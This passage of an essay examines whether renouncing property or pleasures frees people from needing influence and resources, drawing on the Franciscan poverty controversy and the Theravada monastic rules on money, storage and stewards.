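But as Northover and colleagues note, the number of requirements didn't predict collapse from economic trouble or internal disputes, which Sosis and Bressler linked most closely to poor cooperation. Counting rules is also a rough measure of how much a commune demanded, since giving up coffee is easier than giving up sex. And communes that survived for decades had more time to add rules, so their survival may partly explain why they had more of them. The study gives some support to the idea that demanding groups last longer, but much less to the idea that they last because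 their members cooperate better.

Celibacy can also persist because it helps a monk's relatives have more children, a reason unrelated to trust. Alberto Micheletti and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, collected family histories from Buddhist farmers and herders in western China, where parents sometimes sent a son to the monastery. Men with a monk brother had more children than other men, and parents with a monk son had more grandchildren. A monk doesn't compete with his brothers for the family's property or for wives, so they can support larger families.

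This may suit the parents much better than the boy. Suppose he would have had three children. Genetically, a nephew or niece counts half as much to him as a child of his own, so his brothers would need to have six extra children between them to make up for his celibacy. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so they come out ahead if his brothers have four extra. Micheletti and colleagues found in a mathematical model that selection could favour celibacy for a minority of sons, but only if parents made the decision. Venetian fathers who put daughters in convents to save on dowries also stood to gain from their children's celibacy.

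Families that send a son to a monastery may differ from their neighbours in other ways, so we can't be sure that his absence caused the extra births. But the explanation works even if nobody admires the monk, and it doesn't imply that he seeks power. If his parents sent him as a child, his celibacy isn't good evidence of his own goals.

### When the vow looks calculated

Villagers who learn why a man took his vow may stop trusting him, even if he keeps it perfectly. In the original example, they trusted him because a fraud would lose 6 by taking the vow and gain only 4 from their trust. If they discover that he has political ambitions and that their trust is worth 7 to him, they know he would have taken the vow whether or not he was sincere. They also have to worry that a man who keeps a vow because it benefits him may drop it when something else would benefit him more.

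Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) tested this kind of suspicion in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Participants decided whether to help someone at a cost to themselves, and could first check how large the cost was. Other participants then entrusted more money to people who had helped without checking, and those people did return more. A lifelong vow resembles helping without checking, because a novice promises to refuse offers before she knows what they will be. But participants were also less likely to check the cost when they knew that others would find out whether they had, so appearing not to calculate can itself be a response to an audience.

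This gives people who want influence a reason to hide that they want it, and gives an advantage to people who don't want it. An ascetic who has stopped caring what the villagers think has no motive to hide and no act to keep up. Self-denial may therefore bring the most influence to people who aren't seeking it, in which case it would earn them influence even though that wasn't their motive.

Religious communities have long known that people can use self-denial to seek admiration. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his followers to wash their faces when they fast so that nobody will notice. The church historian Evagrius, writing in the late sixth century, relates that the monks of the desert were uneasy about Symeon living on a column and sent a messenger to order him down. The messenger was to drag him off if he refused, but let him stay if he obeyed. Symeon immediately put out a foot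 to climb down, and the messenger told him to stay. However, a fraud who had heard about the test in advance could also have passed it.

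## Whether giving up ownership gives up the means: the Franciscan dispute

The hermit Abraham paid a village's taxes with a hundred gold pieces that belonged to his friends. Eight centuries later, the Franciscans ran a religious order on other people's property. They lived in houses, read books and ate bread, but claimed to own nothing, even as a group. Monks in older orders also owned nothing individually, but they shared in what their monastery owned.

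For about a hundred years, friars, lawyers and popes argued over whether people who live like this have given up anything that matters. If the friars' houses were theirs in every sense except the legal one, owning nothing is a much smaller exception to instrumental convergence than it sounds.

### The Rule of 1223 and the pope as owner

In the order's Rule of 1223, Francis of Assisi told the friars not to make any house, place or other thing their own. He also forbade them to accept money, directly or through someone else, though superiors could turn to "spiritual friends" when the sick needed care or the friars needed clothes. Forbidding both matters because a man whose servant collects his coins still decides how to spend them, even if he never touches them. On money, at least, Francis was trying to give up control as well as ownership.

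An episode at Bologna had already suggested how friars could live in houses without owning them. Thomas of Celano relates that Francis heard people call a house there the friars' own and ordered everyone out, including the sick. They went back to living there as before only when Cardinal Hugolino publicly declared that the house was his.

Hugolino became Pope Gregory IX, who later urged Clare and Agnes to accept property. In 1230 the friars asked him what their Rule required, although Francis had told them in his testament not to seek letters from the papal court. Gregory replied in *Quo elongati*, a bull (a formal papal letter), that the testament did not bind them. He ruled that they could own no property individually or in common, but could use the furniture, books and other movable goods that the order was allowed to have. Houses still belonged to whoever had owned them before, but he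 left it unclear who owned the movable goods.

Gregory also explained how friars could benefit from money without receiving it. Suppose a widow wants to give a friary ten shillings for cloaks. She hands the coins to an agent, who pays a cloth merchant, and the friars get the cloth. Gregory held that the agent acts for the widow, even if the friars suggested him. If the agent runs off with the shillings, he has robbed her, and the friars have no claim against him.

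In 1245 Innocent IV settled who owned the property the friars used. In *Ordinem vestrum* he made the papacy the owner of all of it, except what a giver had expressly kept. He also let the friars use agents to get things that were merely convenient, whereas Gregory had spoken of necessities. Two years later he allowed the order's superiors to appoint and dismiss the men who managed this property in the pope's name.

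An agent whom the friars can dismiss will probably spend as they wish, so Innocent had offered them nearly everything a rich man gets from his steward. The friars seem to have thought he had gone too far. In the 1250s their general chapter, the order's governing assembly, decided not to use those of Innocent's concessions that were more generous than Gregory's. That decision is hard to explain if the friars only wanted to look poor.

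### A house and a loaf

Nicholas III had been the order's protector as a cardinal, and in August 1279 he defended it against critics who called its Rule impossible to keep. Nicholas III, in *Exiit qui seminat* (translated in 1996), distinguished five relations that a person can have to a thing. A house and a loaf show how they differ:

- Ownership. The owner of a house may sell it, leave it to her niece or knock it down. The owner of a loaf may eat it, sell it or let it go mouldy.
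- Possession. A man who bought a house from a swindler may hold it as his own, and the law may protect him from being thrown out by force, even though somebody else turns out to be the owner. A thief can have possession of a loaf.
- Usufruct. A widow with the usufruct of her late husband's house may live in it or let it and keep the rent, but she can't sell it. A loaf yields nothing like rent.
- The right of using. This is narrower. She may live in the house but not let it, and she can go to court if the owner locks her out. With a loaf, she could do little more than put it in a shop window, because she has to leave it whole.
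- Simple use in fact. This is just living in the house or eating the loaf, as a guest does. The guest has no right to either, and the host can end the visit.

Nicholas wrote that human life needs only the last of these. The friars could therefore renounce the other four, individually and as a group, and still eat. He confirmed that the papacy owned their books, movable goods and churches. When someone let them live in a house but kept ownership of it, they had to leave if he changed his mind.

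One difficulty was that Roman law didn't allow a right of use to be separated from ownership forever, because ownership would then be worth nothing to the owner. Nicholas replied that the lawyers had considered only worldly benefit. He argued that ownership was still useful to an owner who let the poor use his goods, because he earned a reward in heaven by doing so.

Critics had also compared the friars to suicides, since people who own nothing may starve. Nicholas answered that they could live on gifts, begging and work. If all three failed, they could take what they needed to stay alive, as anyone may in extreme need, so even this strict form of poverty did not require them to give up self-preservation.

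Nicholas also allowed the friars a moderate use of whatever they needed to live and to carry out their duties. Francis had told them to preach, and Nicholas reasoned that preaching requires knowledge, which requires study, which requires books. The same reasoning could justify a library, a lecture hall and a house near the university. As the order's aims grew, it could use more things without the friars owning any more.

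### How much a friar may use

Some friars thought that a vow of poverty had to mean more than giving up ownership. Peter John Olivi, a theologian from Languedoc who died in 1298, argued that the vow also required *usus pauper*, or restricted use. A friar who ate and dressed like a rich man would be breaking it, even if he owned neither the food nor the clothes. Olivi compared giving up ownership without restricting use to matter without form, meaning that the material of poverty was present but had not been made into poverty.

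The order's leaders and their supporters, whom historians call the Community, answered that a vow must have definite content. A friar can know whether he owns a book, but not exactly how much food is too much, so under Olivi's vow he might commit a mortal sin at any meal without realising it. They agreed that friars should live simply, but denied that the vow required it.

Olivi replied that a vow can be binding even if it sets no exact limit. A friar plainly breaks it by regularly living in comfort, though not by eating one good dinner. Similarly, a man's promise to his wife not to become a drunkard binds him even though nobody can say exactly how many drinks a week would make him one.

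Friars who shared Olivi's concerns became known as the Spirituals. They complained of cellars full of wine, granaries, large churches and lawsuits over legacies, all of which the friars could have without owning anything. In 1312 Clement V tried to settle the matter in *Exivi de paradiso*. He ruled that the friars were bound "not only to those three vows simply and solely" (SermonIndex translation) but also to what the Rule contained about them, which meant keeping the particular restrictions Francis had written down. Clement declined to decide whether the vow of poverty itself included restricted use, and rebuked people who called either opinion heretical. He let friars store food only when they had good reason to think they couldn't otherwise get enough, and left that judgment to their superiors.

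The superiors who had built the granaries also decided whether they were necessary. Some Spirituals in the south of France would not accept this. In October 1317 Pope John XXII, a trained lawyer, ordered them in *Quorundam exigit* to give up their short, patched habits and obey their superiors about storing grain and wine. He wrote that poverty is a great good but obedience a greater one. According to *John XXII, Pope*, an encyclopedia article, the authorities handed 25 Spirituals to the inquisition, and four of them were burned. They died at Marseille in May 1318. In the following years, inquisitors had more than a hundred people burned, many of them lay followers of Olivi in Languedoc.

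The four friars at Marseille are the best evidence in the dispute that some Franciscans cared about something other than legal title. The pope would have owned the grain in those granaries, so the four could have obeyed and kept both their lives and their legal poverty. They also denied that a pope could order them to act against the Rule, and we can't tell whether this mattered more to them than going without stored grain.

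### John XXII's case against use without ownership

John XXII sided with the Community against the Spirituals, then turned to the Community's own beliefs. Franciscans taught that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing, individually or in common, and that the friars were following their example. In 1321 a Dominican, John of Belna, rejected this teaching. Nicholas III had forbidden people to reopen the questions he had settled. In March 1322 John XXII therefore claimed, in *Quia nonnunquam*, the power to revoke earlier rules that experience had shown to be harmful, and he allowed the debate. That spring the Franciscan general chapter met in Perugia and declared its teaching "true and catholic" without waiting for his decision.

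John answered on 8 December 1322 in *Ad conditorem canonum*, giving up the papacy's ownership of most of what the friars used. Clasen's encyclopedia article *Poverty Controversy* records that he also forbade the friars to appoint any more agents to look after this property.

One was about food. John XXII held that nobody can have the use of a thing without owning it if using it destroys it. In law, use means benefiting from another person's property while leaving it whole. Someone can do this with a house but not with bread or wine, which are of no benefit until someone consumes them. John later explained in *Quia vir reprobus* (1329, translated in 1996) that the same difference is why a landlord may charge rent but a lender may not charge interest. The tenant gives back the same house, while the borrower spends the coins and repays the loan with different ones.

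This argument doesn't cover houses or books, because John agreed that people can use them without owning them. For these, he argued instead that the papacy's title was empty. Friars could, with permission, exchange, sell and give away the goods they used, and he asked who would call a person with such powers a mere user. The Roman Church got no income from the property, but agents brought lawsuits over it in the Church's name. He thought it absurd to suppose that an earlier pope had meant to keep for the Church every egg, cheese and crust that someone gave to a friar.

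John also argued that Christians praised poverty because it freed people from worrying about possessions, but that giving up ownership had not done this for the friars. They were no less anxious to get and keep things than before the papacy took over the title. In 1329 he added that a slave worries about the goods in his charge even though his master owns them, and that the friars were "more solicitous" about their goods than the Roman Church, which supposedly owned them.

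John's point about worry bears most directly on instrumental convergence. If the friars tried as hard to get grain, books and buildings as other orders did, their vow had not changed which means they pursued. But his evidence is weak. He offered no examples, and the comparison with the Roman Church proves little, because popes had no reason to worry about a friary's food supply. Friars without secure rights might also worry more than owners do, just as a lodger who can be evicted at a week's notice thinks about housing more than his landlord does. In that case, the friars had given up something real, and the Church's title to their goods was not as empty as John claimed.

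In November 1323 John XXII declared in *Cum inter nonnullos* that it was heretical to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing, even in common, or that they had no right to use, sell or give away the things the Bible shows them having. He reasoned that using something without a right to it would be unjust, and Christ had done nothing unjust. This went beyond the argument about bread, because if just use always requires a right, nobody can justly use even a stool without one.

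Historians disagree about why John went so far. Many think he saw Franciscan poverty as a threat to the Church's authority and property. Brunner (2006), in *Pope John XXII and the Franciscan Ideal of Absolute Poverty*, argues that he disagreed with the friars most deeply about whether human beings can live without owning anything at all. John believed that God gave Adam lordship over the earth before Eve existed and anyone had sinned. On this view, the friars could not recover a lost innocence by owning nothing, because Adam already had ownership when he was innocent.

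### A licence and a right

Bonagratia of Bergamo, a lawyer who had become a friar, had argued the Community's case against the Spirituals and now had to defend the Community against the pope. He appealed publicly against *Ad conditorem* in January 1323, and John imprisoned him. His most memorable argument was that a horse eats oats without owning them, so it is possible to use up a thing without owning it, and a friar can eat bread in the same way.

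The example counts against the claim that using up a thing makes the user its owner, but it doesn't show that a friar is in the horse's position. The horse eats what its owner puts in front of it and can't ask for better oats, store oats for the winter or send an agent to buy more.

Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, had questioned the disobedient Spirituals himself before they went to the inquisition. In 1328 he fled from the papal court at Avignon with Bonagratia and the English philosopher William of Ockham, and the three joined the pope's enemy, Emperor Ludwig of Bavaria. Michael then published two formal appeals against John. *Pope John XXII and the Michaelists* (Brunner, 2014) lists the errors that Michael alleged in *Ad conditorem* in the shorter appeal. One was John's claim that Franciscan poverty was purely verbal.

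Michael objected that if nobody can consume a thing without owning it, then a Benedictine monk owns his dinner, and no monk has kept his vow. John answered that a monk eats what his community owns. If two people own a loaf together and eat it without dividing it, neither has eaten bread that was his alone. This answer covers the Benedictines but not the Franciscans, who had renounced common ownership as well. On John's account, a person can live without property of his own only if he belongs to a group that owns some.

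Michael also pointed to the tithes in the Old Testament, which belonged to God although the priestly tribe of Levi ate them. John replied that giving someone a thing to use differs from giving him the use of a thing. A mother who gives her son a coat for the winter has given him the coat, while a neighbour who lends him one has given him only the use of it. People who put bread in a friar's bowl don't expect it back, so they seem to have given him the bread itself. Nicholas III had agreed that they meant to give it away completely, but had assigned the ownership to the papacy because the friar couldn't own it.

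John's strangest argument was that nobody can have even the act of using something. Before a man eats, his act of eating doesn't exist yet. Afterwards it is over, and while he is eating, part of it is past and part is still to come. This reasoning would also imply that nobody can have a conversation, since a conversation happens over time too.

The most careful reply to John is in Ockham's *Work of Ninety Days*, written in about 1332, which goes through *Quia vir reprobus* almost sentence by sentence. Brunner warns that Ockham was collecting the arguments of John's opponents, so they weren't necessarily all his own. The central argument depends on a distinction between a licence and a right. Someone with a legal right to use a thing may not be deprived of it without a good reason or some fault of his own, and if he is, he can go to court. Someone with only a licence may use the thing until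 the person who gave permission withdraws that permission, and he then has no legal recourse.

A dinner guest has a licence of this kind. He may eat the potatoes, but he can't sue if the host takes them away. The host's permission is enough to make eating them just, which answers John's claim in *Cum inter nonnullos* that use without a right is unjust. The example also answers the argument about food, because the host owns the potatoes until someone eats them, and then nothing is left to own.

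Ockham uses "simple use in fact" more broadly than this. According to notes published by the British Academy, it can mean just an act of using something, with or without a legal right. A thief who eats a loaf uses it in fact, and so does its owner. Since everyone has simple use in fact, the friars' poverty consists in having only that and a permission that someone else can withdraw.

John never had a good logical answer to this, since one can plainly eat bread that one doesn't own. But the distinction between a licence and a right matters in practice only if the owner might withdraw the licence. If the chance of that is 1% each year, the licence will last 100 years on average, which is longer than any friar will live. If the chance is 20%, it will last five years on average. The friar has no legal right in either case, but he can plan a library only if the risk of withdrawal is low.

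### What the friars gave up

The friars gave up ownership and, more seriously, the right to defend their use of property in court, at least in their own name. As Brunner reports, the historian Gordon Leff pointed out that the friars' renunciation depended on a papacy that owned property. They could live without rights because the papacy, the most powerful owner in Europe, held those rights for them.

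The Franciscans gave up ownership but kept the use of goods, and the Community never claimed otherwise. The Spirituals wanted to restrict that use, but they lost. After 1317 a friar's superiors decided how much he used, so an individual friar could be quite poor or quite comfortable under the same vow.

It is harder to say how much control the friars gave up. An individual friar had little, since his superiors told him where to live and what he could keep. The order as a whole had roughly an owner's control over everyday matters. It decided where to build, which books to copy and how much grain to store, and popes did not supervise these decisions closely. Under Innocent IV's offer of 1247, it could even have chosen and dismissed the managers of the property it used.

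The order did not have the final say, as John showed in 1322 when he gave up the papacy's title without the friars' consent and they could do nothing to stop him. Agnes of Prague had faced the same problem with Gregory IX, and Clare's privilege had protected her community only from having to accept possessions. Someone who lives by another person's permission can be made to give up her poverty as easily as her house. John's act therefore counts against his own argument that the title was empty. The friars lived the same way on 9 December as on 7 December, which supports his view that the title had made little difference to their daily lives. But the title was not empty, because he could upset the entire order by giving it up.

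Most friars submitted. Michael's successor as head of the order, Geraldus Odonis, accepted John's rulings on its behalf. Clasen judges that devotion to the order's ideals then declined severely but temporarily. This might mean that the title had affected how friars lived after all, but the pope's quarrel with Michael, whom he deposed and declared a heretic, could have caused the decline by itself.

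The arrangement also gave the friars a new reason to want influence. An owner can withstand a quarrel with the pope, at least for a while, but the friars needed his goodwill because their houses, books and agents all depended on it. From 1230 until the papacy turned against them, they put a great deal of effort into keeping its support through appeals, embassies and treatises. This fits the view that even an ascetic goal creates a need for power.

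### What it takes to own nothing

Someone who sincerely adopts the goal of owning nothing and pursues it with great skill may still have wealth, depending on whose account of ownership she accepts.

If she agrees with Michael and Ockham, she can reach the goal completely and still live in a palace, as long as its owner lets her stay. Only the owner's possible refusal restrains her, so she will want an owner who is rich, patient, inattentive and unlikely to change his mind, and she has reason to be useful to him.

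John meant to show that Franciscan poverty was impossible, but his account would make the goal much stricter. If consuming a thing means owning it, she can't avoid ownership by keeping a full granary in someone else's name, because the grain becomes hers, or her community's, as she eats it. Strictly, she can't eat at all, and the closest she can come is to use very little and store nothing, which looks more like Olivi's life than the life John ordered the Spirituals to lead. John avoided this result in *Quia vir reprobus* by suggesting that a vow to live without ownership doesn't extend to what human life necessarily requires, and that poverty lies mainly in not loving one's possessions. Under the first suggestion she has to decide what is necessary, and under the second she can own a vineyard if she doesn't love it.

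On Olivi's account, the goal has to restrict use as well as ownership, so an ascetic can't meet it by living in a palace that someone else owns. But she then no longer knows exactly when she has failed. If she judges her own case, she may decide that her work needs a bigger library. If her superiors judge it, as Clement V and John XXII wanted, they may have their own granaries to defend. The Community was right that restricted use has no sharp boundary, but ownership has one only because it leaves out most of what makes wealth useful.

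None of these accounts deals with control over things that other people own and use. Abraham decided how to spend his friends' gold without breaking Olivi's standard or Ockham's. Francis came closest to excluding this kind of power when he forbade friars to receive money through someone else. But nobody could give up all control and still act, because even a friar begging for his dinner has to choose whom to ask.

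## Whether monks can depend on donors without handling money: the Buddhist rules

The Buddhist monastic code restricts whom a monk may ask for things and what he may ask for, both of which a begging friar can choose. It also regulates what a monk may own, how long he may keep it, and which words he may use when somebody wants to buy him something.

The code of the Theravada tradition, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka, Burma and Thailand, has 227 rules for monks. Most come with a story about the incident that led the Buddha to make it. The stories may be later than the rules, so they are better evidence of what early monks thought the rules were for than of what happened.

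### A coin instead of a meal

Dhamma.gift's *Rūpiyasikkhāpada*, a translation of the passage on money, tells of a monk named Upananda who got regular meals from a family. One evening the family set aside some meat for him, but their son woke early and cried for meat, so they gave him the monk's share. When Upananda arrived, the father offered to spend a coin on something else for him, and Upananda asked for the coin instead. The father handed it over but complained that the monks took money just as ordinary people did.

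The coin replaced a meal of meat, so Upananda was hardly any richer. But he could spend the coin on anything, whenever he liked, while the meat would just have fed him that morning. Money is useful for almost any goal because it gives people this kind of choice.

The Buddha then forbade monks to take gold, silver or money, to have someone else take it, or to consent when someone deposits it for them. The rule covers coins of copper, wood or resin and whatever else people use in commerce. Wijayaratna (1990), in *Money*, also reads "gold and silver" as any medium of exchange.

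A monk may not accept money even to pass it on to someone else, according to *The Silk Chapter*, part of a modern commentary on the code. The rule therefore covers what he does as well as what he owns. He breaks it even if he accepts a closed envelope without knowing that it contains money, so he has a reason to ask what is inside. Touching gold does not in itself break the rule, because he may pick up jewellery that a visitor has left in the monastery and keep it safe for her.

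A monk who has taken money must give it up in front of the Sangha (the community of monks) and confess. The monks then ask a monastery worker or lay follower to look into it. If he asks what he should get with the money, they may mention that ghee, oil, honey and syrup are allowable, but they may not tell him to buy anything. Everyone may share what he brings back except the monk who took the money. If he buys nothing, they ask him to throw the money away. If he won't, they appoint one of themselves as "money discarder", and he commits an offence if he notes where the money lands. An ancient commentary advises him to close his eyes and throw it into a river, over a cliff or into a thicket.

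A monk who follows this procedure gains nothing by taking money, but the procedure usually depends on his confessing. Ṭhānissaro remarks in *Bhikkhu Pāṭimokkha*, his translation of the code, that monks have only their own consciences to enforce it, and that often nobody else knows about an offence.

Two more rules prevent monks from making a profit. One forbids trading with money. In Dhamma.gift's *Bhikkhu Vibhaṅga*, the Buddha makes this rule after people complain that some monks are behaving like householders who enjoy worldly pleasures. *The Silk Chapter* explains that without the rule, a monk could name a steward and, by wording his wishes carefully, have the steward speculate in currencies for him. Under the rule, he may not even express a wish that the steward invest the funds.

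The other rule forbids barter with anyone except fellow monks, nuns, novices and female trainees, so it covers lay Buddhists as well as outsiders. The rule followed an exchange in which Upananda swapped a handsome patchwork robe for a wandering ascetic's expensive cloak. The ascetic's friends told him the robe wouldn't last, but Upananda refused to undo the exchange. A monk may still ask the price of something, or tell a seller what he has and what he needs and let the seller arrange the rest. This leaves the seller responsible for whether the deal is fair.

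### The steward and the robe

Monks still need things that cost money, and donors may prefer to send money. The code deals with this in a rule about robes. Horner (2014) translates the rule and its story in *Vinaya Pitaka (1)*.

Suppose a merchant sends a messenger with gold to buy a monk a robe, and the messenger asks the monk to accept the gold. The monk must answer that monks don't accept money for robes, though they do accept a robe at the right time if it is allowable. If the messenger then asks whether the monk has an attendant, the monk may point out a monastery worker or a lay follower as the monks' attendant, or steward. He may not say "Give it to him" or "He will exchange it", because that would be giving instructions about the gold.

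The messenger instructs the steward and tells the monk that he has done so. When the monk needs the robe, he may go to the steward and say so, up to three times. He may not say "Give me a robe" or "Get a robe in exchange for me". If no robe comes, he may go and stand in silence up to six times. While standing, he may not sit down, accept food or teach. If the steward asks why he has come, he answers only that the steward knows why.

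The monk may also exchange one spoken reminder for two silent visits. If he speaks v times, he may make 12 − 2v silent visits, so four reminders leave him four visits, five leave two, and six leave none. If he gets the robe by exceeding these limits, he must forfeit it and confess. If he still has no robe after using all his reminders and visits, he must tell the donor, in person or through a messenger, that the gold has not benefited him and that the donor should recover it.

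In the story behind this rule, Upananda demanded his robe on the day of a town meeting. The steward asked him to wait until the next day, because whoever came last to the meeting had to pay a fine of fifty. Upananda grabbed him by the waistband. The steward got him the robe, arrived last and paid the fine. People complained that it was hard to do these monks a service.

The limits therefore protect stewards from monks, but they also make it easy for a dishonest steward to keep the gold, since he only has to wait out six silent visits. Like the Franciscans, the monk has no claim against a dishonest agent, but the Buddhist rule also limits how often he may ask.

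A second passage, which Buddhists call the Mendaka allowance, mentions money for other things. Mendaka was a rich follower who fed the Buddha and his monks and went after them into the wilderness with wagons of food and a herd of cows. He asked the Buddha to let monks carry provisions on wilderness roads. The Buddha agreed, and added that some people leave gold with an attendant to supply a monk with whatever is allowable. Monks may accept those things, but they may not accept or look for gold or silver "by any method", in the translation that Bodhesako quotes in *The Use of Money by Monks*.

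Even strict monks disagree about how much the passage permits. The monk Bodhesako thinks the allowance covers only journeys, because the rest of the passage is about wilderness roads. He also thinks a travelling monk may accept what the attendant buys but may not ask for anything or even hint. Theravada.vn's *A Life Free From Money*, a strict guide for donors, treats the allowance as authorizing ordinary gifts through a steward.

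### Who controls the fund

The donor owns the gold until the steward spends it, and the monk gets the use of the robe it buys, but it is less clear who has control.

Bodhesako argues that whether a monk has accepted money depends on whether he controls it. A monk who can say "use these funds in this way" possesses them, even if someone else holds them. Bodhesako criticises monks who think they are blameless as long as they don't touch money, and who tell an attendant that a monk would find ten bars of chocolate useful.

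A monk who follows the robe procedure passes this test fairly well. He can name the steward, say that he needs a robe, and, according to *The Silk Chapter*, tell the steward not to accept a bad deal. But he can't spend the gold on anything else. Unless the donor has invited him to, he can't ask for a better robe or suggest that two donors pool their money to buy him a fine one.

The procedure restrains a monk less if the steward is devoted to him. If the steward gets him whatever he says he needs 99 times out of 100, "I need a robe" works almost as well as "Buy me a robe". As with the Franciscans' licence, the restraint depends on how likely the other person is to refuse. Even then, the monk can't openly ask for an investment.

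Later practice has given monks more control over money. Vinaya Class' *Money*, a set of notes for present-day monks, applies the robe rule to funds for anything a monk may have, including buildings and printed books. It also allows a community to decide to move money between funds for everyday goods, for example to pay the electricity bill from the cat's fund. By Bodhesako's test, the monks who make that decision control the money, even though they don't own or touch it.

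### What monks may keep, and for how long

A monk with no money could still become secure by storing goods. The code limits this too.

- Food. He may not eat food that he has stored from an earlier day, and except for water and tooth-cleaning sticks, he may not put anything in his mouth unless someone has given it to him.
- Tonics. He may keep ghee, butter, oil, honey and sugar for seven days when he is ill.
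- Robe-cloth. He has three robes, and outside the robe season he may keep extra cloth for ten days, or for a month if he expects enough to finish a robe.
- Bowls. He may keep an extra alms bowl for ten days, and may ask for a new one only when his old one has at least five mends.
- Invitations. If a lay person invites him to ask for what he needs, he may do so for four months, unless the donor renews the invitation or makes it permanent.

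*The Bowl Chapter*, from the same commentary as *The Silk Chapter*, gives the story behind the rule about mends. A potter offered a bowl to any monk who needed one. Monks who already had bowls asked him for larger or smaller ones, until he had no time to make anything for sale and his wife and children suffered.

A monk who asks for a new bowl too soon has to give it up at a meeting where each monk brings his own bowl. The most senior monk may swap his bowl for the new one, the next may swap his for whichever bowl is left, and so on down to the most junior. The offender has to use the last bowl left until it breaks, and he commits another offence if he tries to get rid of it. Everyone else ends up with a bowl at least as good as before, so they have no reason to overlook what he did.

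The limits on cloth and bowls are weaker than they look. A monk can keep a spare bowl indefinitely by formally sharing its ownership with another monk. If he keeps one too long without doing this, the other monks return it to him after he confesses, and he can then keep it for another ten days.

The limits on food are much harder to get around. The code also forbids monks to dig soil or damage living plants, so they can't grow their own food. Unlike Benedict's monks, who had a mill and garden, a Theravada monk who keeps the rules needs somebody to feed him every day.

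An ascetic who wanted to secure thirty years of undisturbed meditation would have good reason to store food. Since the code doesn't let him, he needs the goodwill of his neighbours, and the code sets no limit on how long he may keep a good reputation. He still needs means to his goal, as critics of the idea that ascetic goals are real exceptions to instrumental convergence would expect, but his neighbours can withdraw their goodwill.

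The code restricts how a monk may earn that reputation. If he knowingly makes a false claim to a higher spiritual state, he loses his place in the community for life, as he would for murder. Even if the claim is true, he commits an offence by making it to a lay person. Monks may also banish a "corrupter of families", and Vinaya Class gives the example of monks who took flowers to their supporters. Whoever made these rules evidently expected monks to use holiness and small favours to attract gifts, but the rules, like the Jesuit vow against ambition, don't show how many wanted to.

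### Lay confidence and what donors gain

According to Ṭhānissaro, the Buddha gave ten reasons for laying down each rule. The two that concern lay people are to arouse faith in those who have none and to increase it in those who have some. The others include peace in the community, the comfort of well-behaved monks and the restraint of mental faults. In the stories about taking money and trading with it, the Buddha rebukes the monks by telling them their behaviour will affect people's confidence.

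The monks' code is a better fit than most ascetic texts for the view that self-denial earns influence, because it openly treats public trust as a reason for restraint. It also protects the monks' reputation in a less admirable way, by forbidding a monk to tell lay people about another monk's serious offence unless the community has authorised him.

But monks must confess even breaches that no lay person could have seen, and the texts also give reasons for the rules that don't concern appearances. In a discourse that Bodhesako quotes, the Buddha tells a village headman that anyone who may take gold and silver may also enjoy the pleasures of the senses. Bodhesako adds that money ties a monk to society, since it is useless in a forest, and that buying and selling complicate a life he needs to keep simple to understand his own mind. On this reasoning, money would hinder a monk's final goal even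 if nobody knew he had it.

Donors gain merit, which Buddhists believe brings good results in this life and later ones. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, describes an economy of gifts in which lay people supply goods and monks offer teaching. The benefit to the donor depends on how pure the hearts of the giver and receiver are, not on the price of the gift. A donor who believes this has a selfish reason to care whether a monk keeps the rules.

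Donors also gain leverage over monks. A family that gives food decides what the monk eats and can stop giving at any time. A donor who leaves gold with a steward can take it back. If a monk insults a lay supporter or causes him loss, the community can require the monk to ask for the supporter's pardon.

Monks have a sanction of their own, called turning over the bowl, in which they refuse a person's gifts and so deny him the chance to earn merit. Burmese monks did this to the country's military rulers in September 2007. Their refusal could hurt the generals only because they, or the people they ruled, valued the merit. So monks can use their dependence on alms to exert political pressure, at least while enough other people are willing to feed them.

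### The dispute at Vesali

*Money and Monastics* (Tan, 2003) recounts a quarrel over money in the north Indian city of Vesali, about a century after the Buddha's death. Local monks put out a bronze bowl of water and asked lay people to give coins for the Sangha. A visiting monk named Yasa told the lay people not to give, but they ignored him. The monks then offered him a share, which he refused.

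The local monks accused Yasa of abusing their lay supporters and required him to seek reconciliation with them. He went to the supporters but, instead of apologising, quoted the Buddha's sayings against gold and silver. The supporters decided that Yasa was the only true monk there and offered to supply him with robes, food, shelter and medicine. The monks then charged him with revealing the community's business to outsiders and suspended him.

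Yasa gathered support from monks further west. The dispute now covered ten practices, including keeping salt in a horn, eating slightly after noon and accepting gold and silver. The Vesali monks offered bowls and robes to a respected elder to win him over. He refused the gifts, but his attendant took a bribe. When a large assembly failed to settle the dispute, the monks chose a committee of four from the east and four from the west. One member questioned the oldest monk alive about each practice, who found that nine broke a rule. The tenth, following the habits of one's teacher, was sometimes allowable. Seven hundred monks then recited the monastic discipline.

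The Pali account comes from the side that won the dispute, so we can't simply trust its description of the Vesali monks. But if it is roughly right, lay people don't automatically enforce the money rules. Those in Vesali gave money at first, and sided with Yasa only after he told them what the rules were. Donors have leverage, but they may use it to support lax monks if they don't know or don't care what the code requires.

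### Monks and money today

In *Gift Narration*, Carstens (2022) describes watching a layman hand a monk an envelope of cash near Yangon in June 2007. The monk put it in his shoulder bag, recited some Pali verses, exchanged smiles with the donor and left. *The Silk Chapter* includes both an envelope and a shoulder bag in its examples of breaking the rule against accepting money, but neither man seems to have been embarrassed.

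Scenes like this are probably common. The Nation's *The modern monk and the lure of money* (2017) reports a Chulalongkorn University survey in which most monks said they amassed money and some used credit or debit cards. The newspaper wanted civil law applied if the monks' own council couldn't restrain them, so its summary isn't neutral. The survey also relied on monks to report their own breaches, so it may understate them.

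Monks who accept money have arguments for doing so. Nicolas Thanissaro, in *Why is there a monastic precept forbidding monks and nuns to handle money?*, observes that doing without money is much harder today, especially for a monk who travels alone. Some conservative monks still travel with a lay person who carries the money. Most monks are more relaxed, and use the Mendaka allowance to justify buying meals with donated money. Tan also quotes the scholar David Loy, who thinks the real problem is love of money, and that someone who isn't attached to it needn't fear it. John XXII took a similar view of poverty.

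Other monks argue that the rule forbids only being glad about a deposit, and Bodhesako mentions a bank that holds accounts for such monks without paying interest. He replies that the same Pali verb appears in the rule on sexual intercourse, which excuses a monk who is forced into the act and doesn't consent. If the verb meant "be glad", a monk would be expelled for involuntary pleasure but not for consenting without enjoyment. Bodhesako is convincing about the word, and he is right that the Mendaka allowance forbids accepting money in any way, so it is a poor justification for carrying cash.

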